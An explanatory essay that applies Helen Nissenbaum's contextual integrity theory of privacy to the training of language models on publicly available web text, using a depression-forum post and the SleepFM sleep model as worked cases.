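# Contextual integrity and the training of AI models on publicly available information

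## What is contextual integrity, and how do models come to be trained on public text?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech. She wanted to explain what people felt they were losing when they complained that computers, databases and networks threatened their privacy. The theory holds that people keep their privacy when information about them moves according to the norms of the social setting it came from, and lose it when someone breaks those norms. A patient who describes symptoms to a physician keeps their privacy, but loses it if the physician's office sells the same description to an advertiser.

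The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because of where training data comes from. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, copy text and images from the open web and adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. Much of the material concerns people, and many of those who posted it had other purposes, such as answering a stranger's question on a forum or showing photographs to relatives. Although anyone could view the material, Nissenbaum's theory offers a way to consider separately whether anyone may train a model on it.

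### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, set the theory out as four theses, each building on the one before:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information.
2. Flows are appropriate when they conform to contextual informational norms, or "privacy norms" for short.
3. Five parameters define such a norm: subject, sender, recipient, information type and transmission principle.
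4. An evaluator judges whether a norm is legitimate by the interests of the people it affects, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the context.

Nissenbaum allows that a reader may accept the opening thesis and stop there, or go part of the way down.

Contextual integrity starts from the premise that social life depends on information about people, and that gathering it or passing it on is not wrong in itself. Nissenbaum chose the word "flow" because it is neutral, whereas "collect", "share" and "disseminate" each carry assumptions that the analysis should make openly. The theory therefore conflicts with the idea that privacy is secrecy. If it were, every useful exchange of information would reduce privacy, and people would constantly be giving it up for security, convenience or public health. Nissenbaum thinks that definition puts privacy's moral standing at risk. Under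 contextual integrity, a tenant who gives a landlord details of their finances gives up no privacy, because landlords may reasonably expect to see them.

Privacy also differs from control over information about oneself. The *Privacy* section of *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, quotes Nissenbaum's 2010 formulation, "a right to appropriate flow of personal information", and illustrates it with medical records. Many people would not mind if their doctor passed their records to another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The patient may have controlled neither transfer, but the two differ in who received the records and on what terms.

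A context is a domain of social life, such as health care, education or friendship, made up of roles, characteristic activities, purposes and values. Health care has physicians and patients, examinations and blood tests, and aims such as relieving pain and curing disease. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that her earlier work had given too little weight to purposes and values. She now regards them as the essence of a context and the part people argue about most. For example, people can agree that health care should prevent and cure disease but disagree about which matters more.

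A context depends on what people are doing rather than where they are. Someone at a wedding who asks a cousin, a nurse, about a rash is arguably engaged in health care, while two colleagues gossiping in a hospital canteen are not. Similarly, one page of a discussion forum can contain medical advice, friendship and trade, so the page's address is not enough to determine which norms apply.

Some of the norms in a context govern information. For example, people do not ask co-workers what they earn, and clients expect a lawyer to disclose educational credentials. Nissenbaum prefers "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, while a norm may rest on custom alone and vary between cultures or over time. When somebody breaks such a norm, others commonly react with surprise or anger, which is sometimes how an outsider first learns that the norm exists.

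Contextual integrity also differs from the "notice and choice" approach familiar from websites and apps. Under notice and choice, a company respects privacy as long as it tells people what it does and lets them refuse, whatever the practice is. Nissenbaum accepts that procedure can matter, but she holds that substantive norms about what is and isn't allowed define an appropriate flow of information.

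### One medical norm in five parts

A complete norm specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition under which it passes, called the transmission principle. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Datta, 2018), a talk by a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum, describes such norms as applying within a context, where the subject, sender and recipient each act in a particular role.

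Nissenbaum takes an example from HIPAA, the United States health-privacy statute of 1996. As she gives the rule, a "covered entity" such as a hospital may show patients the notes from their own psychotherapy only if their psychiatrist has approved it beforehand. Written as a tuple, the norm is:

(subject: the patient; sender: the hospital; recipient: the patient; information type: psychotherapy notes; transmission principle: only with the psychiatrist's prior approval)

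Changing any entry produces a different flow, which needs its own norm. If the recipient is the patient's employer, this rule no longer covers the case. If the information is the time of an appointment instead of therapy notes, it would be odd to require a psychiatrist's approval. If the hospital shares the notes in exchange for payment instead of with approval, it is selling them. The subject can also change, because people in therapy talk about their spouses and parents, who become the subjects of information that somebody else disclosed.

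The rule is hard to reconcile with the idea of privacy as personal control, since the patient is both the subject and the recipient but cannot get the notes without the psychiatrist's consent. Nissenbaum treats consent as one of many transmission principles. Information may also pass in confidence, by sale, under legal compulsion, with notice, or on the understanding that the other side will disclose as much in return. Where consent is the principle, it may have to come from a parent or guardian. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution sets a more elaborate condition for searches, since a judge must authorise them and may do so only if the government shows probable cause.

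Nissenbaum insists that an analyst specify all five parameters, though she allows shortcuts where the context makes a value obvious, as when the subject of a medical record is the patient. She has some evidence that ordinary judgement tracks the parameters. In two large survey experiments with Kirsten Martin, respondents judged short scenarios whose details varied, and their judgements were sensitive to every parameter. The studies also supported her view that a description which omits some parameters is ambiguous, so different people read it differently. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of data about Facebook users, shows the danger of focusing on a single factor. People objected to the bypassed consent, but also to the recipient, which many would have found unacceptable on any terms.

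The five-part form is regular enough to write in symbols. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a paper that Nissenbaum co-wrote, expressed norms of transmission in temporal logic, a formal language that can state what must happen before or after something else. The notes rule needs such a language, because the psychiatrist's approval has to come first. In a simplified notation:

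disclose(hospital, patient, notes) → at some earlier time, approve(psychiatrist, disclosure)

The 2006 system has positive norms for allowed actions and negative norms for disallowed ones. It can express many of the privacy notions in HIPAA, the children's online privacy law COPPA and the financial privacy law GLBA. Several questions about compliance reduce to standard decision procedures, which a computer can carry out. The system covers only the descriptive half of the theory, because it can determine whether a disclosure fits a norm but not whether the norm is a good one.

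It is still an open question whether five parameters are enough. Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, for how the recipient uses the information, because American privacy rules so often refer to use. In 2019 Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was worried about corporate takeovers, because one company can get another's data by buying it, even if the law restricts or forbids the flow of that data between them.

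This matters for training because a person who reads a blog post and a company whose crawler copies it receive the same words from the same site, on the same condition that the page is open to all. The difference is in how they use the words. An analyst can express that difference with the five parameters, by describing the recipient as a model developer or by writing a limit on use into the transmission principle, but a sixth parameter for use would make it explicit.

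### The presumption for entrenched norms

Nissenbaum argues that it would be a prima facie violation for the US Census Bureau to hand its raw data to the immigration service, or for a priest to repeat a confession to a third party. Each flow would break an entrenched norm, one already settled in its context, and so would count as wrong unless further evaluation justified it.

Contextual integrity presumes in favor of entrenched norms because Nissenbaum thinks they embody a compromise that a society has already reached among many interests and purposes. She recognizes the objection that norms often take the form they do because they suit the powerful, but she hopes that careful evaluation is as likely as any other method to expose "the tyranny of convention". That hope is reasonable as far as the theory's structure goes, since the presumption in favor of an entrenched norm can be overturned.

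The presumption in favour of existing norms can be overridden, because always favouring them would block beneficial practices and leave no way to criticise a bad norm. The evaluator therefore compares how the old norm and the new practice affect interests, values and the purposes of the context, and recommends whichever does better. In medicine, for example, confidentiality protects both patients and health care itself, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their physicians or stay away. But when a disease is communicable, the purposes of health care can also favour giving a patient's information to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

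A finding that training breaks a norm of publication would therefore move the burden of argument onto developers without ending the argument.

### From web page to model

Training on public text begins with a crawler, a program that requests web pages, saves them and follows their links to more pages. OpenAI runs one named GPTBot and Anthropic one named ClaudeBot. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a public repository of crawled web pages. This kind of automated bulk copying is called scraping. A site's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of the site, but each crawler's operator decides whether to comply.

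Developers then filter what they have gathered. OpenAI (2025) described its own process as excluding sites that mainly aggregate personal information and sites known for spam or illegal content, then removing duplicates. This order avoids searching for duplicates among pages that will be removed anyway.

What remains becomes material for a guessing exercise. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with code that uses them. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next one. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company's example is the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training the model's continuations are largely random. Training consists in reducing a quantity known as the loss, which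 for one token is

loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the next word in the text is "right" and the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the loss is about 3.9. At a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.5. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect grammar, facts, styles of argument and much else.

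The formula treats a rule of grammar and somebody's home address alike, as tokens to predict. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may learn from personal information how names and addresses work in language, and may learn to recognise public figures.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further using instructions, example answers and human preferences. The company then makes the model available through a website or an app, where it answers each question by generating one token at a time, choosing partly at random among plausible continuations. In this way, a sentence that someone posted on a forum years ago can slightly affect what strangers read.

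The effect of any one training sentence is usually too diffuse to trace, but sometimes a model memorizes a text, meaning that its weights store the text in a form from which someone can reproduce it. Regurgitation occurs when memorized text appears in the model's output. Inference, in the privacy sense, means deriving a fact about a person that the source text does not state. (Engineers also use "inference" for running a trained model.) In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, King and Saade (2026) give the example of identifying a person from posts they wrote under a pseudonym.

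OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data, and compares them to a teacher who can explain a subject after long study without reciting the books. This is a fair description of the file format, since the weights are numbers rather than stored web pages, but it does not rule out memorization. King and Saade report that researchers have got models to repeat training text verbatim, and OpenAI itself cites the risk of models repeating training data as a reason for removing duplicates from it.

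### What developers state about public data

The large developers say openly that they train on the public web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists "publicly available information from the internet" alongside public and private datasets and synthetic data (text generated by other models). Anthropic adds that it does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, and that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows industry-standard practice on robots.txt. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) found no meaningful change in this part of the card for version 5.2, which appeared two months later.

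The European Union's AI Act requires somewhat more detail, in a public summary for each general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and dates the ClaudeBot crawl from March 2024 to July 2026. The crawl may include "most forms of publicly available online data". The summary qualifies the promise about robots.txt by saying that ClaudeBot respects such instructions "where appropriate".

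OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the same bracket for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and also reports more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It lists research repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "community and general-interest sites" among the most relevant types of site that OpenAI crawled. The company says that it collected the data from approximately March 2013 to May 2026 and filters it to reduce personal information. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so for much of that period ordinary people posting online had no reason to think about chatbots.

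OpenAI is unusually direct about using what people post in public. If someone takes part in a public discussion forum or writes a public blog, it says, "we may use that publicly accessible content for model training purposes". It describes the personal information included in that content as incidental. Its legal ground under European data-protection law is "legitimate interests", which permits some processing of personal data without the person's consent. OpenAI therefore relies on the page being public, on a legal entitlement, and on the right of people in certain jurisdictions to object afterwards. In the vocabulary of contextual integrity, it does not claim the subject's consent as its transmission principle.

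Google has disclosed less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for a predecessor of the current Gemini 4, mentions "publicly-available web-documents" in a general list of data types. When Stanford researchers asked Google how it acquires its data, it replied that it used most of the industry's methods. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records a score of zero on that question.

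All these statements rely on the phrase "publicly available", which means only that anyone can reach the page without special permission. It does not specify whom the page is about, what kind of information it holds, or in what role the recipient receives it, the details that Martin and Nissenbaum's respondents cared about. The robots.txt file has a related limit, because it is controlled by the site's owner. A person who posts on someone else's forum cannot edit it, and neither can a former spouse whom the post describes.

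King and Saade describe a case that predates chatbots. Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a database of more than four million facial images for training facial recognition systems, partly from old pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In 2019, *New York Times* reporters traced pictures of young children in the database to the people who had posted them, many of them the children's parents. None of those people had known the pictures were in it. Some of the children, by then teenagers or older, said they were frustrated that others were using their images without their consent.

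King and Saade conclude that such reuse violates the context in which people disclosed the data. Under Nissenbaum's framework, that would be a prima facie violation, and showing even this requires showing that Flickr had a norm that excluded the new use. The parents' surprise is evidence of such a norm, but it might equally mean that nobody had yet considered such a use. The parents had let anyone look at the pictures, just as the people whose forum posts and blogs are now in training datasets had let anyone read them. Do the norms under which those people published extend to training a model on what they wrote?

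## Why would information that anyone can read still be protected?

A common view, known as the public/private binary, holds that information is either private and protected or public and free for any use. On this view, people who put something where anyone can read it give up whatever privacy they had in it, so a developer who trains a model on an open forum owes the forum's members nothing on grounds of privacy, even if the training surprises them. The binary has able defenders in philosophy, and American courts have long applied it. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) set out an early version of contextual integrity to answer it.

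### The case for treating public information as free to use

The philosopher William Parent built the binary into his definition of privacy. In *A New Definition of Privacy for the Law*, Parent (1983) defined privacy as the condition in which others do not know undocumented personal information about a person. Personal facts, for him, are those that most people in a given society and period do not want widely known, such as their income, health or sexual habits. He also counted facts about which a particular individual is acutely sensitive, even one as ordinary as their height. Documented facts are those on the public record, in which he included newspapers, court proceedings and government archives.

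For Parent, a discovery can therefore reduce someone's privacy only if the fact is personal and missing from the public record. He imagines a reader who browses old newspapers and finds a story about child prodigies who failed as adults, one of whom became an obsessive gambler and killed himself. Parent accepts that public documents can contain very personal facts, but he denies that the reader has invaded anybody's privacy. He wrote that what belongs to the public domain cannot "without glaring paradox" be called private. The same reasoning would apply to a blog post about the writer's own divorce if an open web page counts as a public record. It seems fair to count it as one, since Parent called such records public because any of us can look them up.

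Parent had a good motive for keeping his definition of privacy narrow. American courts had been using "privacy" to decide cases about contraception, abortion and the refusal of medical treatment, which he thought were about liberty. The Supreme Court also gave him legal authority for leaving out public records when it affirmed in *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975) that privacy interests fade once information appears on the public record. But as Parent acknowledged in *Privacy: A Brief Survey of the Conceptual Landscape* (1995), his definition awkwardly implies that he loses no privacy if somebody finds an obscure fact about him in an old newspaper and republishes it to millions of readers.

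Charles Fried, a legal philosopher whom Nissenbaum quotes, drew a similar line for a different reason. He defended a strong legal right to control information about oneself, but only within a limited area that each society defines by convention. Outside that area, he thought, other people inevitably and justly compromise our privacy by exercising their own rights. His argument is harder to rebut than Parent's because a critic cannot do so by proposing another definition of privacy.

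Nissenbaum calls the appeal to other people's freedom the normative "knock-down" argument against privacy in public. Suppose a woman walks downtown in a red sweater. The colour of her sweater is hardly sensitive, so it takes little to outweigh any claim she has over that information. She made no attempt to hide it, so she cannot reasonably expect to take it back. To give her control over it, the law would have to make passers-by look away, forget what they saw or keep quiet about it. Even Jeffrey Reiman, a philosopher who considers privacy essential to forming a sense of self, conceded that privacy includes no right "never to be seen even on a crowded street".

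American judges have reasoned similarly about police searches. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police had a trash collector set aside one man's garbage and give it to them. The Supreme Court found that people who put out garbage for strangers to take cannot reasonably expect privacy in it. In *United States v. Scott* (1992), tax agents pieced together documents that the defendant had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide. An appeals court compared the shredded documents to a private conversation in a public place, which others may overhear, and allowed officials to apply "human ingenuity and scientific advances" to evidence from the public domain. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer in a helicopter at 400 feet saw what he thought were marijuana plants. Justice O'Connor agreed that the search was legal because the public flies at that altitude so regularly that nobody can expect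 not to be seen from it.

*Scott* is the most useful of these cases to a developer, because the court saw no reason to treat discarded material differently once new techniques could extract more from it. O'Connor's opinion supports the binary less than it seems to, because it relies on customary behaviour. She asked how often people actually fly at 400 feet, and the answer might have been different for a rarer kind of aircraft. These cases concern what the police may do without a warrant, so they are weak authority on what a company may do with billions of web pages.

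### The open-access defence of scraping

The argument from plain view is now used in disputes over crawlers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital-rights group, treats automated access to public information as a central benefit of a free and open internet. Journalists and watchdog groups scrape websites to investigate discrimination, security researchers to find flaws, and the non-profit Internet Archive to preserve historical copies of pages. In June 2026 EFF criticized two projects at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. One would let publishers use robots.txt to signal that they object to AI-related crawling. The other would let sites verify crawlers' identities cryptographically and block those they had not approved. EFF fears that site owners would gain a veto over lawful access and then charge for it, shutting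 out archivists, researchers and small companies that cannot pay.

By July, New York's legislature had passed a bill that would make it illegal to crawl news sites without revealing who operates the crawler and every possible future use of the data. Three members of Congress from both parties had also introduced a federal bill against crawlers that conceal their identity (*Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*, 2026). EFF replied to such proposals that some valuable scraping has to be anonymous. The Markup, a non-profit news site, investigated whether Amazon favoured its own brands over better-rated competitors by using crawlers that identified themselves as ordinary Firefox browsers. Amazon could have blocked the crawlers if it had recognised them. Internet Archive's *Don't Kill the Good Bots in the Fight Against Bad Bots* (2026) adds the example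 of libraries that archive disappearing websites. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies and so an interested party, objects that the New York bill would also apply to search engines and link previews.

I̶n̶ ̶a̶l̶l̶

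## Which flows of information does training create?

"Training on public data" covers several events besides the one at issue in disputes over scraping, which is a crawler copying a page. Someone stores the copies and may publish them as a dataset. A developer uses them to adjust a model's weights, releases the model and lets it answer users. Contextual integrity requires describing each event separately, because the sender, recipient and terms may differ, and a norm that permits the copying may not permit the rest.

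Developers seldom go into that much detail. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) criticises OpenAI and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI for defending their practices by saying that they collect only "publicly available" data. Data brokers have defended their dossiers on individuals in a similar way for decades, by pointing out that the contents came from public records.

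### A post on a support forum

Suppose a woman joins an online support forum for people with depression. Under a nickname, she writes that she has felt empty since the spring, that her medication has stopped working and that she has not told her husband. Anyone can read the forum without an account. Other members reply, several of them with accounts of their own illness. As a tuple, the flow is:

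(subject: the writer and, to a lesser extent, her husband; sender: the writer; recipient: forum members and visitors; information type: symptoms, treatment and a secret within a marriage; transmission principle: open to every reader, in exchange for support)

People could dispute the last entry, because the page's settings show only that it is open. Exchanging support is a custom, and a visitor who reads without replying breaks no rule. Still, she chose this forum over a public page under her own name, which suggests she had a particular audience in mind.

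In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) observe that some people tell a support forum what others would tell only a few friends or relatives. They warn against mistaking publicly available text for text that its author meant for the public. One of their examples is a programmer who posts a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see them, as contact information for people who want to discuss the code.

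### From the forum to the chatbot

When a crawler copies the thread, the subjects and the words stay the same, and her post still travels by its usual route, from the forum's server to whoever requests the page. But the recipient is now a company, or an archive such as Common Crawl, that will not reply to her or disclose anything in return, so the unwritten half of the transmission principle no longer holds.

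Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places. The camera's owner can argue that any passer-by could have seen the same people, but those people could also have seen the passer-by. They cannot see whoever is watching through the camera.

The crawler's operator also receives far more than any one reader. A member might come across one of the woman's posts, while the operator may collect everything she wrote there over five years. Nissenbaum uses the example of a shopping cart, arguing that ten people seeing its contents on ten occasions is not equivalent, for privacy, to one party recording and storing them. King and Saade add that collection on this scale makes previously obscure information available to AI models.

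Sometimes the forum's owner sells the material, as Reddit did when it licensed its content to Google. The owner then becomes the sender and the transmission principle becomes sale.

Common Crawl creates a new flow of information when it publishes its copies online, not when it stores them. It is the sender, and the recipients are whoever downloads the collection, for whatever reason. They receive it under the dataset's terms, which need not reflect the forum's customs. If the woman later deletes her post from the forum, she cannot recall the downloaded copies and probably does not know who has them. A developer that crawls the forum itself and keeps its dataset private avoids this flow.

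The adjustment of the weights comes next, and it is the hard case, because it is not obvious that anybody receives anything.

The developer can release the model in two ways. It can publish the weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone can then download. Those numbers may hold the text of the post if the model memorized it, or they may hold nothing from the post that anyone could recover. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, so that nothing about the woman reaches outsiders until the model produces output.

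Suppose a stranger then asks a chatbot why antidepressants sometimes stop working. The chatbot gives a general answer drawn from many posts, articles and leaflets, and the woman is no longer the subject. In rarer cases, the output repeats her words, or enough of them to identify her. She is then the subject again, and the recipient may never have visited the forum.

It is less clear who sends an output. *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier research, including work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that names an AI agent as the sender when it shares a user's details with a third party. That is convenient for a program that fills in forms for someone. However, participants at a June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity worried that calling software an "agent" can obscure who is acting and whose interests the software serves, according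 to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026). For a chatbot, it seems better to name the company that runs it as the sender, since the company decides what the chatbot may disclose and can be held responsible for the result.

The table sets the original post beside each later event. Entries in bold differ from the original.

| Event | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
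|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | The writer and her husband | The writer, through the forum | Forum members and visitors | An account of depression | Open page, in exchange for support |
| Copying by a crawler | The writer and her husband | The writer, through the forum | **The crawler's operator** | An account of depression | Open page, **with no support in return** |
| Release of a dataset | The writer and her husband | **The dataset's publisher** | **Anyone who downloads it** | An account of depression | **The dataset's terms of use** |
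| Adjustment of weights | **Disputed** | **The developer, if anyone** | **Nobody, or the model** | **Small changes to numbers** | **The developer's own decision** |
| Release of the weights | **Nobody, unless the text is recoverable** | **The developer** | **Anyone who downloads them** | **Numbers that may hold the text** | **The model's licence** |
| Output to a user | **Usually nobody in particular, occasionally the writer** | **The developer, through the model** | **The user** | **General statements, occasionally the post itself** | **The chatbot's terms of service** |

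The defence that the page was public is most plausible for the crawl, which departs least from the original flow. It is much weaker when a chatbot repeats the post to a stranger, because by then almost every part of the flow except the subject has changed.

A changed entry does not prove a violation. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some flows have no governing norm, which leaves their appropriateness indeterminate.

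### Is the weight update a flow or only a use?

Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from party to party. A weight update seems to involve only one party. The developer starts with a copy of the post, its computers calculate how to change the weights, and it ends with the same copy and a slightly different model. In its simplest form, the update is:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

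The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The learning rate, η, is a small number that keeps the step short. The algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of texts, so the step that includes the woman's post also depends on texts about unrelated subjects, and later steps may undo the post's effect. If the post is 300 tokens long and the dataset holds 10 trillion, the post makes up three of every 100 billion tokens.

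This is why defenders of training compare it to reading. A visitor to the forum might read the post, understand depression better and tell nobody about the woman who wrote it. Hardly anyone would say the visitor had violated her privacy, even if that understanding later helped the visitor comfort a friend or write a novel. OpenAI relies on the same intuition when it compares its models to a teacher who has studied a subject. Nissenbaum reports that defenders of companies that derive new facts about people from data they already hold make a related argument, citing the First Amendment and the "right to think and reason".

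The analogy is fair to the update itself, but it doesn't justify the copy that the developer had to obtain first. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, discuss two close friends who meet to talk about their personal lives. If one secretly recorded the other, the person recorded would probably feel that their friend had broken a norm of friendship, even though the recording would contain only what that friend had already heard. Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin add that the secret recording would be illegal in twelve American states.

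A defender of training could reply that the copy is incidental, since a web browser also copies a page to display it, and that a developer could delete its dataset after training. This reply would help a developer that did delete its dataset.

The analogy also assumes that a reader will be considerate about what they later repeat. Brown and colleagues point out that people memorize sensitive information, and that surprising secrets are especially memorable. People respect privacy by judging whether to repeat what they know. Brown and colleagues explain this judgement with two of the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which are to say no more than the occasion calls for and to say only what is relevant. A nurse who recognised her neighbour in the forum post might remember it for years and never mention it.

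Reading is harmless partly because readers can be discreet, so comparing training to reading excuses training only if the developer ensures something similar. In 2022, Brown and colleagues thought existing methods could not ensure this. Developers can now put what King and Saade call "guardrails" on a model's output, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without those guardrails.

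If a model has memorized the post, a later user may be able to obtain the text from it, as researchers have shown with other training data. In that case, the update is like microfilming a letter, which delivers the letter to nobody at the time but allows someone else to read it later. Developers often will not know at the time of the update whether a particular post will be recoverable.

An analyst could avoid the difficulty by counting the model as a party, but then every update would be a flow from the developer to the model by definition. The same approach would make a spell-checker a recipient of every text it corrects. How to fit non-human systems into the five parameters was also an open question at the 2026 symposium, in a discussion of software that monitors school pupils' online activity.

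The training update seems more accurately described as a use of information by a recipient that already holds it. The update also becomes part of a flow if someone can later recover the text from the released model. If nobody can recover a post, no information about its writer moves after the copying and any release of the dataset. If training on the post still wrongs the writer, the wrong must lie in those earlier flows or in the use itself.

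### Should use be a sixth parameter?

Anupam Datta's proposal for a "use" parameter would let an analyst describe that remaining case directly. Compare a crawler that builds a search index with one that gathers training text. Both may copy the woman's post from the same server on the same open terms, and one company may run both. The tuples would differ in a sixth entry:

(…; use: directing searchers to the forum)

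(…; use: training a general-purpose model)

The search engine sends people to the forum, where they encounter its members and customs. The chatbot answers them somewhere else.

The parameter matters even more when there is no crawler. King and Saade note that large platforms such as Google and Meta also train models on their own users' personal data. If the owner of the support forum trained a chatbot on members' posts, it would already have received every post through running the site. The subject, sender, recipient and information type would stay the same, and there would be no new transmission for a transmission principle to apply to. Only the use would change, from hosting a discussion to building a product.

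Defenders of the five-part version can include the restriction in the original transmission principle, so that members post on condition that the owner uses their words only to run the forum. Computer scientists who work with the theory often do this. *GoldCoin* (2024), which applies language models to privacy law, lists both purpose and authorization as examples of transmission principles. *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes a patient sharing medical data with a doctor "for a medical check up", and treats that phrase as the transmission principle.

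Engelmann and Nissenbaum show that the five parameters can account for many restrictions on how information is used. HIPAA specifies the proper recipients of health information and what they may do with it. Academic researchers promise their human subjects limits on the handling of their data. Lawyers and teachers have professional duties in any flow they take part in, so an accurate description of the recipient's role already implies restrictions on use. Engelmann and Nissenbaum keep to the five parameters in the body of the paper, but their abstract lists "the purposes for which the information is used" among the factors weighed in contextual integrity. Nissenbaum expressed sympathy for Datta's proposal in 2019 and evidently still feels it, though she has not formally adopted the proposal.

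Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) do make this change in *CA-CI*, which extends the theory by treating purpose as a separate parameter. It also adds minimum thresholds for human dignity, taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach. In slides for a USENIX conference in June 2026, Schaub explains that the existing version of the theory makes it difficult to track a shift in use within the same context. An explicit purpose parameter would help an analyst notice when a use diverges from the original intent, as with the forum owner's chatbot.

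The purpose of a use is different from the purpose of a context, which *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) describes as the reason the context exists in society. For example, a support forum might exist so that people with depression can help one another. Its owner might build a tool that finds old advice for new members, or might sell a general writing assistant trained on the same posts. Both uses are new, but the search tool fits the forum's purpose much better.

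There is a little evidence that people consider how information is used when they judge a flow. Chanenson and Chetty, who presented at the 2026 symposium, interviewed nineteen high-school students about software their schools required. The students judged data-sharing mainly by its purpose and less by the type of information. This finding supports Datta's side, although nineteen interviews cannot establish a general rule and the students had little choice about the software.

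One objection is that a use parameter would extend the theory from the movement of information to everything that happens to it. For example, a company that trains a model on forum posts may profit unfairly from unpaid writing, but this is not obviously a privacy complaint. Another objection is that the company itself usually states the purpose, and can define it so broadly that it justifies more collection than users would expect. Noah Apthorpe raised this problem at the symposium in connection with data minimization, the European rule that limits personal data to what is necessary for a specified purpose.

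These are reasons to examine stated purposes closely, but they do not help with the forum owner's chatbot. Unless the original terms restricted use, the five-part description stays the same, even though members would surely notice a change. It therefore seems worth adding purpose as a sixth entry, either as a separate parameter or as a required clause in every transmission principle.

### When nobody yet knows the later use

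A use parameter helps only if someone can specify the use. For a general-purpose model, an accurate description of the use at the time of the crawl would be something like "training a model that will do whatever its users ask", and the recipients of its output are equally open-ended. The developer of a general chatbot could probably comply with the disclosure rule in New York's crawler bill only by writing that the use could be anything.

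At the 2026 symposium, Yeh, Hanley and Shvartzshnaider examined this problem in biomedical foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large collections of health data and then adapted to particular tasks. Their case study was a model that combines readings from several sensors to help diagnose sleep problems and improve sleep. Developers of such models often combine data that patients supplied in different contexts and under different consent terms, and may not know all the future applications when the data are collected. One risk the researchers raised was that insurers could use a health model or its output in their risk assessments.

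Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider do not name the sleep model in their summary, but SleepFM fits the description and shows how the difficulty arises. Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues trained it on more than 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from about 65,000 people (*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, 2026). The largest part came from Stanford's sleep clinic, whose recordings date back to 1999. Another part came from a company that gathered recordings at 240 American facilities between 2004 and 2019. Doctors had referred most of these people for a suspected sleep disorder or another condition that required overnight monitoring.

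Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to match brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals from the same five minutes of sleep. This stage needed no labels except the type of each signal, so it used no information about disease. In the second, Thapa and colleagues linked the Stanford recordings to later diagnoses in the patients' health records and trained a small additional network to predict those diagnoses.

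SleepFM predicted 130 conditions from a single night's sleep with a concordance index of at least 0.75. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order of risk, so guessing would score about 0.5. SleepFM scored 0.85 for dementia and 0.84 for death from any cause.

A patient who spent a night at the clinic in 1999 would probably have said the recording was for finding out why they slept badly. Whatever they signed, they could not have had this kind of model in mind. Predicting dementia may still serve the purposes of health care, since a neurologist warned several years in advance might be able to help. But an insurer could use the same prediction to raise the patient's premium. Both could use the same weights, so it is impossible to tell from a description of the training alone which of these flows the patient's recording will support.

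Huang and Waeiss found a similar pattern in 52 research proposals that had gone through Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. They identified 23 flows of information, of which 17 crossed from one context to another through secondary use, later deployment or both. Only 19 of the proposals explicitly discussed privacy, and those often covered only the risk that someone might identify a person in the data. Many of the researchers had apparently given little thought to where their data or models might go next, even in proposals for an ethics review.

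An evaluator could wait and judge each use of a model as it appears. That avoids condemning the model for things nobody has done with it, but by then the people in the training data have few ways to correct or delete what the developer used, as King and Saade point out. Brown and colleagues prefer to decide before training. Because a language model may pass text to any audience, they would train it only on text that people explicitly intended for fully public use, now and in the future. Their rule would exclude the woman's post and much of the web.

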